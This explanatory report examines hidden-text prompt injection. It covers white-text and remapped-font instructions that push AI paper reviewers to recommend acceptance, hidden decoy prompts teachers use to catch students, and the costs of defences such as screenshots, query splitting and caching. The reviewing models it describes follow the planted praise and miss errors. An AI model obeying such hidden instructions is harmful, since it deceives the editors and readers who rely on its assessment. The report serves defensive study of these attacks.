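Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, measured how such a prompt affected AI reviews of a medical paper. They made three flawed versions of one urology paper, with errors in the methods, results or discussion. They then added a white-on-white sentence that praised the paper and recommended acceptance. Three models reviewed the papers with and without this sentence, 30 times in each condition, under either a neutral prompt or a strict one that encouraged criticism. The table shows the mean scores under the neutral prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5.

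| Model | Without hidden text | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |

Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. Under the strict prompt, Gemini and Claude still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it gave higher scores and recommended only minor revisions.

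The hidden sentence also made the reviews less thorough. The share that found every planted error fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Nearly all of this drop came from the version with flawed methods, where the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. The models reviewed the other two flawed versions poorly even without hidden text, finding every error in less than 0.5% of reviews.

The size of the effect should not be assumed to hold for current models, because all three models tested were small, inexpensive ones from 2024 or early 2025. Thirty reviews of the same manuscript are better evidence of a model's consistency than of how it would treat other papers. In the IntraGuard tests of early 2026, GPT-5.2 often recognised hidden text as malicious and ignored it. Liu and Ming found, however, that Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the other services usually reported hidden claims as part of the document.

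Choi and colleagues did not test page images. Screenshots would not have shown the white text, so the scores should have matched those for the clean manuscript. Screenshots would also hide the instruction in a more elaborate version of the attack in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a later test of AI reviewers. Its altered papers use a remapped font, so an extractor finds an instruction where the page displays harmless text, such as a copyright notice. A reader who looked for suspicious blank areas would find none, but a model given a screenshot would read only the notice.

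### Hidden prompts in real courses

DoPE uploaded whole files in its exam experiments, whereas in classroom cases many students copy a question from a web page and paste it into a chatbot. The pasted question includes any hidden text, which students would leave out if they retyped the question.

On 20 July 2026, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, posted a TikTok video about a midterm question on the Industrial Revolution. He had included an instruction in the question, hidden in white text, to mention Madagascar in a way that made no sense. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reported that 32 of the 35 students in two classes handed in answers with nonsensical mentions of Madagascar and failed that part of the exam.

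The figure of 32 includes at least one false accusation. Fisher (2026) reported a week later, in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, that two students had contested their grades and one had succeeded. That student had seen the hidden sentence in dark mode, where white text is visible, and had followed it, believing it was part of the question.

In this case, the same question looked different on different students' screens, so it had no single rendered page. A screenshot taken in dark mode would have shown Gibson's instruction, and a student who sent that screenshot to a chatbot could still have been caught.

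Only three students in these two classes went unflagged, so at most three AI users escaped detection. If the other 31 all used AI, the detection rate was between 91% and 100%, depending on how many of those three also did. The false-positive rate is almost unknown because at most four students were innocent, one of whom was flagged.

Teague's *I Set A Trap To Catch My Students Cheating With AI* describes a history assignment with hidden text asking for a Marxist perspective on a book about a slave rebellion in 1800. Teague identified 33 of 122 papers this way. When the whole class was then given a chance to confess, another 14 students admitted using AI.

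Those 14 confessions are unusual evidence of how many students a trap can miss. If no one else used AI and all 33 flags were correct, the detection rate was 33/47, or 70%. But the other 75 students had little reason to confess if they had used AI undetected. If all 75 had used it, the rate would be 33/122, or 27%. Teague doesn't explain how the 14 avoided the trap. They may have edited out the Marxism, retyped the question, sent a screenshot or used AI for only part of the paper.

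Instead of punishing the 47 students, Teague set them a reflective essay, again with hidden text in the instructions. By Teague's count, one of the 36 who completed it used AI. The students may have decided to write honestly, but by then they also knew about the method and had good reason to look for hidden text.

The Renegade Coder's *Experimenting With Hidden Prompts on Exams* describes a take-home programming exam in which the teacher, Jeremy Grifski, hid prompts in some questions and told students in advance that they were there. Grifski made the hidden text transparent to keep it invisible in dark mode. The same students repeatedly chose the planted answers, which no one working from the visible question could have reached.

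The median grade was 81.5%, compared with 87% on the first exam in an earlier term. Grifski had also started drawing questions from a larger bank, which made it harder to prepare students, and doubted that cheating was common enough to explain the whole drop. The account does not include the number of students caught, so a detection rate can't be calculated from it.

Grifski has since removed the prompts, mainly because of the risk to innocent students. Students were allowed to copy code from the exam into an editor and run it, so they could have copied the hidden line too and got the wrong answer. Screen readers can also read hidden text aloud to blind students. Grifski had marked the prompts so that screen readers would skip them, but still worried about students with disabilities. Oswalt and Williams report in *Professor uses hidden word to detect AI use on midterm exam* that Gibson doesn't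 intend to use the method again either.

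## Time and money per assessment

Screenshots and query splitting require manual work, model calls, billed tokens (the word fragments or image patches that providers charge for) and waiting. A recruiter who screens CVs with a model pays for the calls and tokens and waits for the results. A student who sends an exam to a model does the same, but one on a flat subscription mainly spends time capturing pages or copying questions. The teacher spends time reviewing the students whom the decoys flag.

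### Minutes at the keyboard

DoPE reports a timing study of retyping, which removes all hidden text from an exam. Fifteen participants took about 18 minutes on average to retype 20 questions, or 54 seconds per question. The study did not cover screenshots or query splitting. DoPE's appendix lists 30 seconds for screenshots and three minutes for splitting, but doesn't explain how those figures were obtained.

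If the figures are comparable, retyping takes 36 times as long as taking screenshots and six times as long as splitting the query. The researchers argue that 18 minutes of typing discourages misuse, but this helps the teacher only if students don't think of using screenshots.

A script can convert every page to an image, which takes the recruiter almost no time per CV. Doing this by hand in a chat window is slower for long documents. The Claude chat accepts 20 images per message, according to *Vision*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, so a 60-page file takes three messages.

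### The price of a page image

Anthropic divides an image into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and bills one token per block:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The price of a screenshot therefore depends on its resolution and not on how much text the page contains. The table applies the formula to a US letter page on Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens. The last row uses the 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens per page that Anthropic's *PDF support* calls typical.

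| What the model receives | Tokens per page | Price per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Image at 96 dots per inch | 1,140 | $4.56 |
| Image at 150 dots per inch | 2,714 | $10.86 |
| Image at 170 dots per inch | 3,484 | $13.94 |
| Image at 300 dots per inch | up to 4,784 | up to $19.14 |
| Extracted text | 1,500–3,000 | $6–12 |

Qwen3-VL-8B reached its best accuracy on questions about ten-point type at roughly 170 dots per inch. At that resolution, a page image costs slightly more than a page of dense text. The price stops rising near 200 dots per inch because Anthropic shrinks larger images to fit a limit of 4,784 tokens. Models older than Claude 4.7 have a limit of 1,568 tokens, which reduces a letter page to about 112 dots per inch. The lower resolution makes the page cheaper, but it makes footnotes harder to read as well as any tiny hidden text.

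Screenshots can cost less than uploading the PDF itself. Anthropic converts each page of an uploaded PDF to an image, extracts its text, and charges for both. If the service used images at 170 dots per inch, 1,000 dense pages would cost $20 to $26 as PDFs and $14 as screenshots. Screenshots avoid the charge for the extracted text, which is also the part that carries the hidden text.

How much more images cost than text depends on how full the page is. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens as text and 7,000 as text plus images, so the images use about six times as many tokens as the text.

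The gap is wider still for the short tool outputs that Pictionary turns into images. Zhang and colleagues report that a square image 1,024 pixels wide uses about 700 tokens on GPT models and 1,350 on Kimi-K2.6 and Anthropic's models. A typical output in their customer-service benchmark, τ²-Bench, uses about 60 tokens as text, so the image uses about 12 to 23 times as many. A typical output in their software-repair benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses about 500 tokens as text.

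These figures vary by model. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for an image of the same size, or about half a cent at $4 per million tokens.

### The price of a complete task

Zhang and colleagues found that using images raised the cost of a complete task by 26 to 55% across three models and two benchmarks, even though a single output can cost many times more as an image than as text. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the cost of one customer-service conversation rose from 8.2 to 10.3 cents, and the cost of one attempt at a software repair rose from 35.2 to 48.4 cents.

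The total rises less because the instructions, tool descriptions and the rest of the conversation remain text. Suppose a call contains 5,000 tokens of such text and one 60-token tool output. Replacing the output with a 1,350-token image increases that item's token count more than 22-fold but raises the total by 25%, from 5,060 to 6,350.

A one-off assessment of a CV includes much less fixed text, so the percentage increase is larger. A recruiter who has been sending only extracted text should therefore budget using the price per page rather than the 26 to 55% figure.

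Haiku solved fewer of the software repairs with images, which helped raise the average cost per solved repair by 59%, from 53 to 85 cents. Retried edits may account for some of the extra tokens.

Haiku's reported costs evidently include a discount for reused text. The software repairs with text input averaged 2.02 million tokens each. At Haiku's normal input price of $1 per million tokens, each would cost at least $2.02, almost six times the reported amount. Users whose software doesn't reuse text would pay considerably more.

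### When images use fewer tokens than text

Research on optical compression suggests that images could become cheaper than text. The technique stores text as an image, from which a trained model recovers the words using fewer tokens than the text itself would need. Zhang and colleagues cite *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) as evidence that images can use up to ten times fewer tokens with almost no loss of text.

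At that rate, a page with 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens would need only 150 to 300 image tokens. Under Anthropic's formula, 300 tokens cover a letter page at about 50 dots per inch, where ten-point type is only 7 pixels high. Several of the models tested earlier would struggle to read text that small. At 96 dots per inch, the text of a dense page takes 1.3 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the image, but at 170 the image takes more.

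Users therefore currently get a small part of the possible saving on dense pages and none on short outputs. They benefit from better compression only if the provider adopts it and charges for fewer tokens.

### What splitting adds

The cost of splitting depends on how much material each call repeats. Let the shared instructions contain s tokens and the document d tokens. A single call has an input of s + d. If the user divides the document into k parts that don't overlap, each call contains the instructions and one part. The parts add up to d, so the total input is

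ks + d.

If every call includes the whole document, the total is

k(s + d).

In the first arrangement, the extra input is (k − 1)s, which doesn't depend on the document's length and costs little if the instructions are short. In the second, each page of the document adds to the cost k times.

For a form with 20 items, 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 5,000-token document, a single call has 6,000 input tokens, which cost 2.4 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. Splitting the document across twenty calls, each with the full instructions, brings the total to 25,000 input tokens, or 10 cents. Including the whole document in each of the twenty calls brings it to 120,000 input tokens, or 48 cents.

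Asking the 20 questions one after another in the same chat costs even more, because each request resends the conversation so far. If each question and answer adds 200 tokens, this adds 38,000 tokens in total. The user pays for 158,000 tokens without getting separate calls.

Combining the answers can require further calls. RobustRAG's keyword method needs one more. Shen and colleagues' contradiction check needs 45 comparisons for ten answers before the final call, although a smaller model can make them.

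These sums cover only the input. Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 4.5's output as for its input. Splitting a list of questions doesn't necessarily make the answers longer, but a model that reasons before it replies may repeat some of its reasoning in every call.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which studies how to protect illustrated multiple-choice questions from AI, estimates what a teacher would pay to calibrate the protection for a 20-question assignment. Calibration takes 600 small calls with images per model, which at July 2026 prices cost $3.02 on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.91 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. At the same rates, a student who sent the 20 questions separately would pay about 10 cents on Claude or GPT and 3 cents on Gemini.

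That estimate allows about 1,000 input tokens and a single output token per call, with no reasoning. If an output token cost five times as much as an input token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question would make each call six times as expensive.

### Caching and parallel calls

Caching lets a provider reuse its processing of text or images that several calls share at the start of their prompts. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store material for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models and, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5.

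In the 20-item example, the first call with the whole document would store 6,000 tokens at 1.25 times the normal price, and the other 19 calls would each read them at a twentieth of the normal price. Together, the 20 calls would cost as much as 13,200 tokens at the normal price.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 6,000 | 2.4 cents | – |
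| 20 calls, one part each | 25,000 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 20 calls, whole document each | 120,000 | 48 cents | 5.3 cents |

The middle row stays at 10 cents because the calls share only the 1,000 tokens of instructions. In a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation, the minimum length for a cached prompt was between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. If Opus 5.5 has a similar minimum, the shared instructions are too short to cache.

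With caching, sending the whole document with each question can therefore become cheaper than sending each page separately, but it also puts the hidden text in every call. A recruiter who wants to confine an injection to one page may have to pay more than one who only wants a separate answer to each question.

Running calls in parallel reduces the wait but can lose the discount. If each call takes ten seconds, 20 calls take 200 seconds in sequence and about ten in parallel, provided the service accepts them all at once. But Anthropic explains that stored material becomes available only after the first response begins, so 20 simultaneous calls could not reuse any. If each were charged the storage price, the total would be 60 cents instead of 5.3. The user can avoid this by sending one call, waiting for its response to start and then sending the other 19 together.

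For a short document, caching reduces the price more than the delay. When Anthropic introduced caching for the Claude 3.5 models, it cut the wait for the first word from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds with a 100,000-token prompt, but only from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds with a 10,000-token prompt.

Employers who don't need an immediate answer can save money with batch processing, though it is too slow for a student in the middle of an exam. Anthropic's pricing page listed a 50% discount for batches in 2025, and users can combine it with caching.

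### Reviewing the flags in a class of 200

A teacher who uses decoys spends little on model calls. DoPE calls a model only for unclear long answers, or about 83 times for a class of 200 students answering 20 questions each. At half a cent each, these calls would cost about 41 cents.

Human review costs far more. DoPE states that a few minutes per flagged case are typically enough to tell a false flag from a real one. The next table assumes four minutes per case for the earlier class of 200 students, in which 40 copy from a model and 14 of the flags are false.

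| Method used by the 40 students | Extra time, all 40 together | Flags | Teacher's review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | none | 51 | 3 h 24 min |
| Query splitting | 2 h | 48 | 3 h 12 min |
| Screenshots | 20 min | 15 | 1 h |
| Retyping | 12 h | 14 | 56 min |

The screenshot row uses the 2.3% detection rate, the more plausible of DoPE's two contradictory results. If the rate were 82.3%, the teacher would have 47 flags and need 3 hours 8 minutes. The last row assumes that retyping removes every decoy, so all the flags in that row are false.

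If the teacher's time is worth $40 an hour, reviewing the 51 flags from whole-file uploads costs $136, over 300 times as much as the model calls. The teacher spends 56 minutes of that time on honest students' work. When the copiers use screenshots, the review takes an hour, but the teacher still spends 56 minutes of it on honest students' work.

Four minutes is enough time to look at the answers but not to talk to the student. Meeting all 51 flagged students for 15 minutes each would take the teacher another 12 hours 45 minutes, and each innocent student would spend the meeting defending honest work. The teacher also has to prepare the doctored exam, have its accessible versions checked and replace it with a clean copy before using it in lessons. The researchers give no times for these steps.

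Manual review can also be the largest cost for a recruiter who wants to know which applicants hid text. For 1,000 two-page CVs, screenshots at 170 dots per inch cost about $28 on Claude Opus 5.5. Murray's detector would need about 12 hours on a laptop, based on its average speed on a set of mostly short CVs, but it can run unattended. A detector with the error rates of the CrackedPDFs hybrid would flag about 50 of the CVs, and checking them at four minutes each would take 3 hours 20 minutes. A recruiter who only wants to keep hidden text away from the model can skip the detector and the review, and pay only the $28.
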